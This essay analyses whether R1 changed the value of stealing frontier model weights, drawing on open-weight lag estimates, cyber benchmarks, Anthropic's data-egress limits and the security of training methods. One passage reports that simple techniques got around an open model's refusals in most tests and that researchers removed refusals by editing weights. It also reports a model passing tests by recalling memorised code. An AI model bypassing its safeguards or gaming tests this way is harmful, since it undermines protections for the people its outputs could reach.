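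The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by three months on average, or about seven points on the index. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months, or eight points.

Epoch AI compares an eight-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, helps explain how a lag can look like four months by one measure and eight by another. It scored 151.6, while GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind a slightly better model and eight months behind a slightly worse one. The margins of error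 are also wide, and its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159.

A lag measured in months can also mislead. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts back from an open model's release to the first closed model that scored at least as well. By this method, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was only 3.4 months behind, because it matched GPT-5.4 with 51 points on an Artificial Analysis index. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already had 60 points. A thief would have wanted Fable 5, and nobody could know in June how long open models would take to match it.

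Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that is right, Epoch AI's estimate of four months could be closer to eight. However, some of the difference between public and private results may come from how the models are hosted. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host open-weight models, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should.

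Two government institutes, including CAISI, tested GLM-5.2 soon after its release. CAISI found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, then six months old, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software benchmark.

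The other test came from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which looked only at hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute used two kinds of test:

- **Separate tasks.** The models attempted 70 problems, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that usually take an expert. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as one from five months earlier.
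- **Simulated networks.** Here the models had to carry out a whole attack in many steps. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months old and not one of the best models at hacking.

UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not try to tune its set-up to them. But it warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

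By October, Z.ai had a better model, GLM-5.3. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that its cyber capabilities matched those closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. 80,000 Hours gives a similar figure for the best Chinese models across dozens of tests. Outside hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

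| Source | Date | Models | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | best open-weight models | many benchmarks | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | best open-weight models | many benchmarks | 4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | overall capability | about 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | hacking | about 4 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | hacking | 4 to 7 |
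| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | hacking | 6 to 7 |
| 80,000 Hours | late 2026 | best Chinese models | dozens of tests | 6.5 |

These estimates use different tests, so they don't show a reliable trend. Most of those from 2026 are between four and seven months. A thief who needed two months to put a stolen model to use would then be ahead of open models for two to five months. Even that short lead may matter. UK AISI calls the lag a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Someone who stole the weights could have such a model before that time was up.

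### Larger gaps in hacking

As with V4 Pro, the average lag hides large differences between skills. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes scores for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because of its ability to attack software. These are some of them, in per cent:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | 95.5 | 97.7 |
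| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing problems in real software | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 39.3 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | turning known flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 |

A mathematician would hardly notice which of the two models he was using. Someone who wanted to break into computers would notice immediately.

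ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can (a program that uses the flaw to attack). Models get credit for intermediate steps, such as reproducing a crash or reading memory they shouldn't have access to. The most serious achievement is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

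UK AISI and CAISI used this benchmark in July 2026 to test Kimi K3, which Moonshot had just released through its own service and planned to publish as an open-weight model within days. K3 scored 32%, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* and Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) both give the exact score as 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models.

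The gap was wider for completed attacks. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. A partial exploit is of limited use to an attacker, so completed attacks are probably the better measure of what an attacker would gain from stolen weights.

The institutes also had K3 attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful closed models completed it in six and seven.

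UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this one success that K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once given initial access. But the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

The assessment was preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run. The institutes switched off the safeguards that normally surround the American models. The American companies' customers therefore could not have obtained these results, but a thief could have, since he would have no reason to install the safeguards on his own computers. This makes the comparison suitable for judging the value of theft.

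Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports similar findings in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found K3 substantially more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks, but K3 had no verified successes on the company's hardest set of challenges.

### How quickly GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap

These results would be a strong reply to the "theft is unnecessary" argument if the gap had not narrowed within weeks. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that in 410 attempts on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits and Mythos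 Preview produced 56.

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it has an interest in showing that open-weight ones are dangerous. But it has no obvious interest in saying that a free Chinese model nearly equals its own, and Z.ai's figures support a similar conclusion. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, close to the 57.2% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The same figures put Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at 78.0%.

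A thief who stole Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have had a clear advantage in writing exploits for about four months. By the end of August, the thief could have downloaded a model that wrote exploits almost as well, and Mythos 5 would have been the model worth stealing.

Good scores on known software may exaggerate what GLM-5.3 can do elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an experiment in which Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and had the model look for them. Code the model recalled from its training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Such recall would help less with software whose code is secret. Irregular had also seen closed models do the same, so the problem isn't specific to GLM-5.3.

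Irregular also gave GLM-5.3 thirteen attack scenarios, and the model completed three, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. But Irregular said closed models had begun to make the same kind of progress eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2.

Some attackers, such as criminals who want to read files on Firefox users' computers, already have no need to steal model weights. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the interval between the day Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix and the day Firefox users receive the update. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the published fixes and built working exploits for six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to gain access to files on the computer.

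### Models that developers have not released

Most of the lags above start from a model's release date, but a thief can take the weights before then. When R1 impressed people by matching OpenAI's o1, OpenAI already had a better reasoning model, o3. It had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out, but did not release it until 16 April 2025.

Epoch AI's index allows a rough comparison: o3 scores 147.3, the May 2025 update of R1 scores 142.2, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scores 146.5. Almost a year after OpenAI announced o3, DeepSeek's published models had only just caught up with it. The margins of error overlap, and OpenAI may have improved o3 between announcing and releasing it. Even so, somebody who stole o3 in January 2025 would probably have had, for most of that year, a better model than any DeepSeek had published.

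In the illustration, stealing a model four months before its release extends the thief's lead from two months to six. This assumes that open-weight models catch up four months after the release, which is eight months after the theft.

Outsiders also can't distil an unreleased model, because they have no access to its outputs. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview had partly the same effect, since only organisations it had chosen could use the model. Z.ai nevertheless had a model with similar abilities four months later. Withholding a model delays rivals, but evidently it doesn't stop them from building a similar one by other means.

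### What a thief can do with weights

Another objection is that weights, unlike outputs, allow unlimited private use and retraining. This is a good reason to think distillation is a poor substitute for theft, but it hardly applies to downloading, which offers the same freedoms. Kumari reports that Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals by editing the model directly, and that the model could still do most of its normal tasks. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques that don't involve editing the model got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests.

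Downloaded models are also cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that a single long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone who stole Opus would not pay Anthropic's prices, which presumably include a profit, but would need the chips to run a model that may be much larger than the downloadable ones. An attacker with a limited budget might prefer seventy attempts with V4 Pro to one with Opus, if V4 Pro was good enough for the job.

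Compared with downloadable weights, stolen weights therefore mainly offer a better model with the same freedoms. They could also help the thief train his own next model. Somebody running o1's weights could have recorded the chain of thought that OpenAI hid from its customers, and generated as many training samples as his chips allowed without anyone noticing. The thief's next model would keep some of the benefit after the stolen one was out of date. The simple formula for the marginal value of theft leaves this out, so it probably underestimates how much a company or government with good researchers would gain.

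### What happens if developers cut off access

Distillation works only while the rival can access the closed model's outputs. How much this matters depends on how much Chinese companies rely on distillation, which people still dispute. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". If so, the first premise of the argument is true only while American companies fail to stop the extraction.

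Albergotti (2026) argued in *Washington confronts China's open-source models* that American chip export controls had kept China from developing full frontier models but not from developing efficient, distilled ones. On this view, better defences against distillation would close the route that the controls had left open.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the gap could grow from three to six months to about nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and to the reasoning of closed models. In the illustration, if the lag grew from four months to nine, the thief's advantage would grow from two months to seven, and the total benefit would be about twelve times as large. A company that could no longer copy a model's answers would have much more reason to steal its weights.

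That estimate is a projection, and it assumes that distillation was important. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, instead attributes R1's gains mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and thinks that stopping distillation would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress". The evidence from R1-Zero supports him on R1, but it is less certain that he is right about the newer models, whose developers have published less convincing evidence that they were trained without outputs from American models.

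Nobody can cut off access to models that people have already downloaded, but those models become outdated just as stolen ones do. If Chinese companies fell further behind, the newest closed model would become more valuable to a thief, even though R1, V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 remained free.

### Does guarding weights achieve little?

A small marginal value of theft doesn't mean developers can stop guarding their weights. The second premise is that the thief's gain wouldn't justify the effort and risk of the theft, and part of that effort and risk exists only because the weights are well protected.

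Suppose, with invented numbers, that stolen weights would be worth $10 million to a foreign company and that getting past the developer's security would cost $50 million. The company would have no financial reason to steal them. If the developer then concluded that nobody wanted its weights and removed its security, the theft might cost $100,000, and the company would have a strong financial reason to try.

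The argument that R1 made theft unnecessary would justify leaving the weights unguarded only if they were worth almost nothing to a thief. For that to be true, a model developed without stolen weights would have to catch up before the thief could use them. This was roughly the case for o1's mathematics in January 2025, but not for o3 or, a year later, for Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits.

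A more modest version of the argument is harder to dismiss. Protecting weights against the most capable states is extremely expensive. If it preserves a lead of only a few months, the money might do more good elsewhere, for instance in repairing the software that both stolen and downloaded models can be used to attack. Whether it would depends on what someone could do in those few months, which estimates of the lag don't measure.

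## Did R1 make the protection of weights more urgent?

Some people drew the opposite conclusion from R1. They reasoned that if DeepSeek could come this close to OpenAI by itself, it would know how to use OpenAI's weights, and that the United States had only a small lead left. Covino and Delaney made this case in the first half of 2025 in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. They wrote that DeepSeek's success had revealed "just how fragile America's lead is" and that the real danger was the theft of models American companies had not yet released.

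Other prominent responses to R1 were about chips instead. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published nine days after R1 came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the release made limits on chip sales to China more important. He did not mention weight theft. At RAND, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim also took R1 as a reason for smarter export controls. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* argued that efficient training methods make chips more valuable, because a company with more chips can use the same methods to build a better model.

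Amodei did discuss theft in an interview with ChinaTalk soon afterwards. Together, these sources contain four arguments for guarding weights more closely after R1, some stronger than others.

### A skilled rival that is short of chips

Stealing a finished model lets a team skip the training run, which helps most if the team has good engineers but few chips. A team without good engineers would struggle to use the model, and a team with plenty of chips could train its own.

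AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, is built around such a team. Its fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, does impressive work but trails the American company OpenBrain by about six months, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. In February 2027, Chinese spies and hackers steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. Russian spies in the scenario also routinely steal American research secrets, but Russia gets little use out of them because it has no notable AI project.

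DeepSeek's engineers were clearly skilled, though Amodei thought V3 was better evidence of this than R1, since V3 contained the real engineering innovations and R1 essentially replicated what OpenAI had done with o1. He told ChinaTalk that running a stolen model would not be very difficult, but that using it to develop the next one would be "substantially more difficult", because its makers had optimised it for their own computers. This would probably have been less of an obstacle for DeepSeek than for most thieves, because its engineers had just shown that they were very good at getting a large model to work efficiently on the chips they had.

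DeepSeek may not have been short of chips in January 2025. Amodei guessed that its reported 50,000 Nvidia chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had, and wrote that DeepSeek was not substantially more constrained than they were. He expected the gap to grow a lot with the next generation of chips. If he was right, the argument was fairly weak when R1 came out but would become stronger as the export controls took effect, because a company that can no longer buy enough chips to train a frontier model has more reason to steal one.

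Amodei told ChinaTalk that the H20, a chip Nvidia could still legally sell to China, was unsuitable for training models but good for running them. A company with many H20s might therefore be able to run a stolen model that it could not have trained.

The usual reply is that a thief needs a lot of chips to run the model at scale. How many depends on what he wants to do with it. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight for every token, and generating text takes about two. For a model with *N* active weights and *D* training tokens:

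$$6ND = 2N \times 3D$$

Training on *D* tokens thus takes about as much computing as writing 3*D* tokens. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same computing could produce roughly 44 trillion tokens of output. Two invented thieves show how differently this works out:

- A hacking group that generates a billion tokens a day would need about 120 years to use as much computing as the training run did.
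- A laboratory that runs 100,000 copies of the model as automated researchers, each writing 50 tokens a second, would use that much in about 100 days.

These figures overstate how much use a thief could get from a stolen model, because they leave out the text the model has to read and because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than in training. A shortage of chips would still hardly stop an intelligence agency from using the model to attack computers. The shortage would be a serious problem for anyone trying to automate AI research, which is why DeepCent has to scramble to get Agent-2 running efficiently after the theft.

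### Does a narrow lead need more protection?

Covino and Delaney write that experts put China only 7 to 10 months behind. Amodei uses the same figure in his essay, but to compare one DeepSeek model with American models that much older, not to estimate how far behind China was in general.

Amodei cared about the size of the lead because a longer one would give American companies time to make sure their models were safe. He told ChinaTalk that the United States could hope to be two years ahead at most, and that companies might then spend six months of that time on safety. With a seven-month lead, they could hardly do that. He also thought it would be "quite challenging" to protect the most powerful models from theft by foreign states for two years.

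A developer with a wide lead has more to lose from theft than one with a narrow lead, because a thief who takes the newest model catches up whether he was seven months behind or twenty-four. A narrow lead therefore doesn't need more protection than a wide one.

Security also has a cost. Suppose that tighter security slows a developer's research by 10%, so that it loses 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would wipe out a lead of *L* months, the security is worth the delay when it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than:

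$$p = \frac{1.2}{L}$$

For a lead of 24 months, *p* is 0.05, so the security has to lower the chance of theft by more than 5 percentage points. For a lead of 7 months, the reduction has to be more than 17 points. If months of lead were all that mattered, R1 would have been a reason to accept less delay for security.

The calculation changes if a small lead can grow into a large one. Amodei wrote that AI systems may help to make better AI systems, so that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". AI 2027 puts numbers on this idea. Agent-1 lets OpenBrain make algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI, and Agent-2 triples the speed. If the leader works at *m* times the ordinary speed and its rival at the ordinary speed, the gap after *t* months, measured in months of ordinary research, is:

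$$\text{gap}(t) = \text{gap}(0) + (m-1)\,t$$

A six-month gap would grow to 12 months after a year with *m* = 1.5, or to 30 months after a year with *m* = 3. If the rival stole the model, it would have the same research assistant, though it could run fewer copies if chips were scarce. In the scenario, stealing even the weaker Agent-1 would speed up China's research by nearly 50%.

On this view, the leader should protect its weights because of the lead it could soon have. That is a good argument if AI research speeds up this much, but it depends on what the newest American models can do for their own developers, not on R1. It would apply just as well if DeepSeek were two years behind.

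AI 2027 is a story written to be concrete, and the theft in it is not evidence that one will happen. According to its text, events could unfold up to about five times slower or faster. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China again steals Agent-2 while more than six months behind. This shows that people who think hard about the subject find the theft plausible, which is some reason to take the risk seriously, but it isn't independent confirmation.

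### Upgrading a stolen base model

DeepSeek used about a twentieth as much computing to turn V3 into R1 as it had used to train V3. Amodei also thought that producing R1 was "probably very cheap" once V3 existed. A thief would therefore not need the finished reasoning model, because he could take the base model and do the remaining training himself.

If the base model costs *B* and the later training costs *P*, stealing the base model saves the thief this share of the computing:

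$$\frac{B}{B+P}$$

By DeepSeek's figures, the base model accounted for 2,788,000 of the 2,935,000 GPU-hours used to train R1, or 95%. A developer that secured its finished models but left a base model on a less secure server would be protecting only one of the two files that matter, and arguably the less important one.

This argument for alarm about American weights has two problems. DeepSeek had already published V3's base model, so stealing an American one would help only if it was clearly better. The low cost of the second stage was also temporary, because the technique was still new. Amodei wrote that companies were already working to increase their spending on that stage to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Once the second stage costs as much as the first, stealing a base model saves only half the total cost, and a thief would do better to steal the finished model.

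### Models that developers restrict

A developer can restrict access to a dangerous model, but not to a stolen copy of it. Anyone who stole Mythos Preview, for example, would have obtained the hacking ability that Anthropic was trying to withhold by limiting the model's release.

Covino and Delaney were already worried about this in early 2025. They cite a test in which a model took 246 distinct actions to get into a simulation of the network of Equifax, an American credit bureau that hackers had breached in 2017. They thought China could use stolen models to find unknown software flaws and attack American infrastructure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, went further in its later testimony, *The AI Security Landscape*, stating that the leading models can now perform complex hacking tasks by themselves, including finding new vulnerabilities. The testimony describes this as part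 of a long trend, not a sudden jump, but the benchmark it uses to show the trend measures software engineering, where progress may have been smoother than in hacking.

A thief who wanted a model only for hacking would not need to catch up in AI overall or own many chips. A few months with the model could be enough to do damage, even if an open-weight model later matched it.

R1 contributed almost nothing to the danger. It solved only a sixth of the hacking challenges in CAISI's Cybench test. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a model's power is what matters. He did not want a very powerful model to reach China through theft or publication, and he thought a weak one was no concern either way. By that standard, the closed models of 2026 made weight security more urgent, and they would have done so even if DeepSeek had never released anything.

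### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

There is little public evidence of such thefts. The Cipher Brief article lists two security failures at leading developers, but describes neither as involving a model's weights. In 2023, someone got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of how its AI systems were designed, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about AI.

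The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* considers whether DeepSeek had stolen weights. It concludes that outsiders cannot tell, but that the lack of secondary signs makes theft unlikely. It adds that only the victim is likely to notice such a theft. A company that did notice might prefer to keep quiet, so the lack of public cases is weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be for a crime like bank robbery.

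Google (2026) said in February that its threat researchers had not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled, patient hackers who often work for states. They had often seen distillation, which Google calls model extraction, by private companies around the world.

Google's next relevant report, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 8 September, was more worrying. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026), Google found that state-sponsored spies and extortion gangs increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of 2026. They targeted the government, the military and healthcare as well as AI companies. A Chinese state group that Google calls UNC6508 sought AI research at academic, medical and military institutions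 in North America.

In some cases, the attackers did take models. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026), a Japanese article about the report, describes attackers who stole a healthcare organisation's own AI models and drug research, then threatened to publish them unless it paid a ransom. Other attackers took source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that generates media with AI.

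These cases show that criminals now consider AI models worth stealing, which was mostly a prediction when RAND wrote about it in 2024. But the victims are organisations that use AI or build specialised models, and neither article reports that anyone obtained the weights of a frontier model. The largest attack on Google's own models that ITmedia mentions was distillation, using more than 100 million prompts, a thousand times as many as the attack Google had reported in February.

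A state might also have good reasons to wait before stealing weights. In AI 2027, Chinese leaders expect OpenBrain to detect a theft and improve its security, so they may get only one chance. They must either steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model and risk that tighter security will stop them. If a state waited for this reason, there would be no sign of stolen weights for years, and then it would take the most valuable model it could reach.

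*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, reports a poll of security professionals at AI security workshops. Most gave the same answer when asked whether a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030, and Dean took their answers as a sign that security was far from adequate against states. The answers are predictions, and people who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most. But they also know more about how easily skilled attackers get into companies.

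### What developers did after R1

Anthropic's main step was to activate a set of protections called ASL-3 in May 2025. In the accompanying report, Anthropic says the security measures protect model weights against non-state attackers. The measures include controls on which software runs on staff computers, a formal process for changing systems, and two-party authorisation, which prevents one employee from approving sensitive access alone.

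The most interesting measure limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the size of the weights helps the company protect them, because security systems can block unusually large transfers. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limits so low that a thief could hardly get the weights out unnoticed, even after breaking into much of its network.

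The arithmetic is simple. The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the speed at which he can send it. For weights of 2 terabytes, the size Dean uses:

| Speed at which data can leave | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 7.6 months |

At the lowest speed, stealing the whole file would take longer than most estimates of the open-weight lag. A narrow lead therefore makes this defence more effective, since the developer only has to delay the thief for as long as the model is worth stealing. But answers to customers also leave the network. Sending 50 tokens a second to each of 100,000 customers, at about four bytes per token, takes 20 megabytes a second, so the limits have to treat this traffic separately.

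The plan for these measures predates R1. Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic had written its policy about a year and a half earlier, with competition between the United States and China in mind. The policy already included ASL-3, to protect against strong non-state attackers, and ASL-4 and ASL-5, to protect against states. It tied each level to the capabilities of Anthropic's own models, not to competitors' releases. At the time of the interview, Anthropic was at ASL-2, which he described as strong but fairly ordinary security for a technology company. RAND had already called in May 2024 for investment to begin immediately. Covino and Delaney's proposals, by contrast, explicitly respond to DeepSeek.

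Dean estimated from outside the companies how secure their weights were in December 2024. He used RAND's five levels with a stricter definition, which requires a company to have a 95% chance of stopping attackers of a given kind from stealing its weights within two months. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2, which covers professional hackers but not criminal syndicates or spies among the staff, and thought Google might be at level 3. His main reason was the risk from insiders, as he assumed that about 1,000 employees at the leading startups worked with the weights every day. These ratings are informed guesses, not audits, and they predate Anthropic's ASL-3 measures.

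Dean also expected R1 to make security less of a priority for American companies in 2025, the opposite of what Covino and Delaney wanted. Because DeepSeek had brought open-weight models closer to the frontier, he thought these companies would gain more from letting many employees work with the weights. He expected this to change in 2026, once models became good enough at AI research for the lead to compound.

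Stopping a determined state would take much longer. Amodei thought it possible with help from the American government and from AI models that defend their own networks. Dean's forecast allows about 12 months to go from level 3 to level 5, even if the government treats it as a top priority and AI systems are better than people at security. That is longer than most estimates of the lead, so a developer that started only once it had a model worth stealing would finish after most of the model's value to a thief was gone.

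## Did R1 shift concern from weights to algorithmic insights?

Limits on outgoing data, such as Anthropic's, help protect model weights, which are terabytes in size, but not the knowledge of how to train a model. DeepSeek described its method for turning V3 into R1 in a single public paper, which might seem to show that American companies had been guarding the wrong thing.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its report on weights, calls this kind of knowledge algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems materially better. An insight can concern pre-training (a better architecture or a way of cleaning data), post-training (GRPO would belong here) or running a finished model (a way to answer with less memory). The term excludes weights, raw data sets and anything already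 in textbooks. Knowing what fails can also be valuable. For example, DeepSeek's warning that models learn to exploit a neural network that scores their reasoning could save a rival an expensive experiment.

### Why a method can be worth more than a model

Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, but that model soon goes out of date. A thief who steals an algorithmic insight still has to train a model, but can use the insight in every model trained afterwards.

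If a company with 10,000 chips learns a method that cuts the computing needed for a given result to a quarter, its chips can do the work of 40,000 in every later training run. Stealing a model's weights would save it only one run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots much more usable. Someone who stole it before it was published would have had no model to deploy, but could have improved every language model they trained afterward.

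Insights also go out of date, because other people find them or publish them. What the thief gains is the extra computing multiplied by the time until he would have had the method anyway. In the example, the method is worth 30,000 extra chips:

- If he would have had it four months later, the theft was worth 120,000 chip-months.
- If he would have had it three years later, it was worth 1,080,000 chip-months.

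The same few lines of code can therefore be worth nine times as much in one case as in the other, depending only on how long the secret would have lasted.

The thief also needs chips of his own. With 100 chips, the fourfold saving gives him the equivalent of 400, which is still far too few to train a frontier model. He could sell the method to somebody better equipped, but if he only wants to use a good model, stealing weights would serve him better. A company like DeepSeek, with thousands of chips and engineers who could apply a new method quickly, would gain much more from the method.

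### How fast methods improve

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Anson Ho and others found that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year (2^(12/8)). Seven weeks after R1's release, Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls about fourfold a year.

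The difference between these figures compounds, so after three years the lower one gives a gain of about 23 times and the higher one 64 times. They also measure different things. Ho's data end before the first reasoning models, and Amodei gave a rough figure in conversation. Both are averages over many improvements, so neither is much help in estimating the value of a particular secret.

They do give a rough idea of what a lead in methods is worth. If methods improve by a factor of *a* each year and one company is *L* months ahead, its chips do the work of this many of its rival's:

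$$a^{L/12}$$

| Lead in methods | At 2.8 times a year | At 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 2 years | 8 | 16 |
| 4 years | 64 | 256 |

### The warning of June 2024

The best-known argument for guarding methods is older than R1. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made it in June 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought that stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods behind them would do little for China. Weights would become critical once companies had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do intellectual work about as well as people. But companies were already developing the methods for building AGI, including reinforcement learning and the use of text written by models. He therefore argued that the methods needed the highest level of security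 years before the weights did.

Aschenbrenner estimated that the secrets could be worth as much to a Chinese competitor as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing power, while American chip export controls perhaps tripled costs. He used a rate of improvement of about 3.2 times a year, so a 10-fold gain would take two years and a 100-fold gain four. His estimate therefore depends on American companies being two to four years ahead, and he expected them to be years ahead if they kept their secrets.

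Most estimates from 2026 put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. If DeepSeek's methods were behind by the same amount, learning American algorithmic secrets would help it about as much as having 1.4 to 2.2 times as much computing power, which is useful but far less than 100 times. The real figure could be lower, because a company with fewer chips has to make up for the shortage with better methods. It could also be higher if training on American models' outputs hid how far behind DeepSeek's methods were.

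Aschenbrenner was right that reinforcement learning would be the next big step. He also wrote that without the American breakthroughs, Chinese companies would be stuck when they ran out of text to train on. DeepSeek's release of R1 seven months later would look like a failure of that prediction if he had not also predicted that the labs would leak their key breakthroughs to China within one or two years. Given both predictions, it is hard to think of a Chinese success that would have counted against him.

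### Did the method leak?

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 without publishing its method. About four months later, DeepSeek published a method that worked. This could mean that secrets leak and companies should guard them better. It could also mean that competent rivals make the same discoveries independently, so secrecy delays them by a few months at most.

Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* dates the first leak about o1 to November 2023, ten months before the model's release, when people knew the project as Q*. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, said he assumed that Chinese spies were downloading all American AI research every night. But nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek had inside information about o1.

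The case for independent discovery is stronger. DeepSeek's researchers had published GRPO before OpenAI announced o1, so they already had the algorithm. Other American companies also caught up quickly. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that reasoning models came first from OpenAI and that Anthropic had since made its own innovations. He was worried about Chinese espionage, but he described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as leading American companies.

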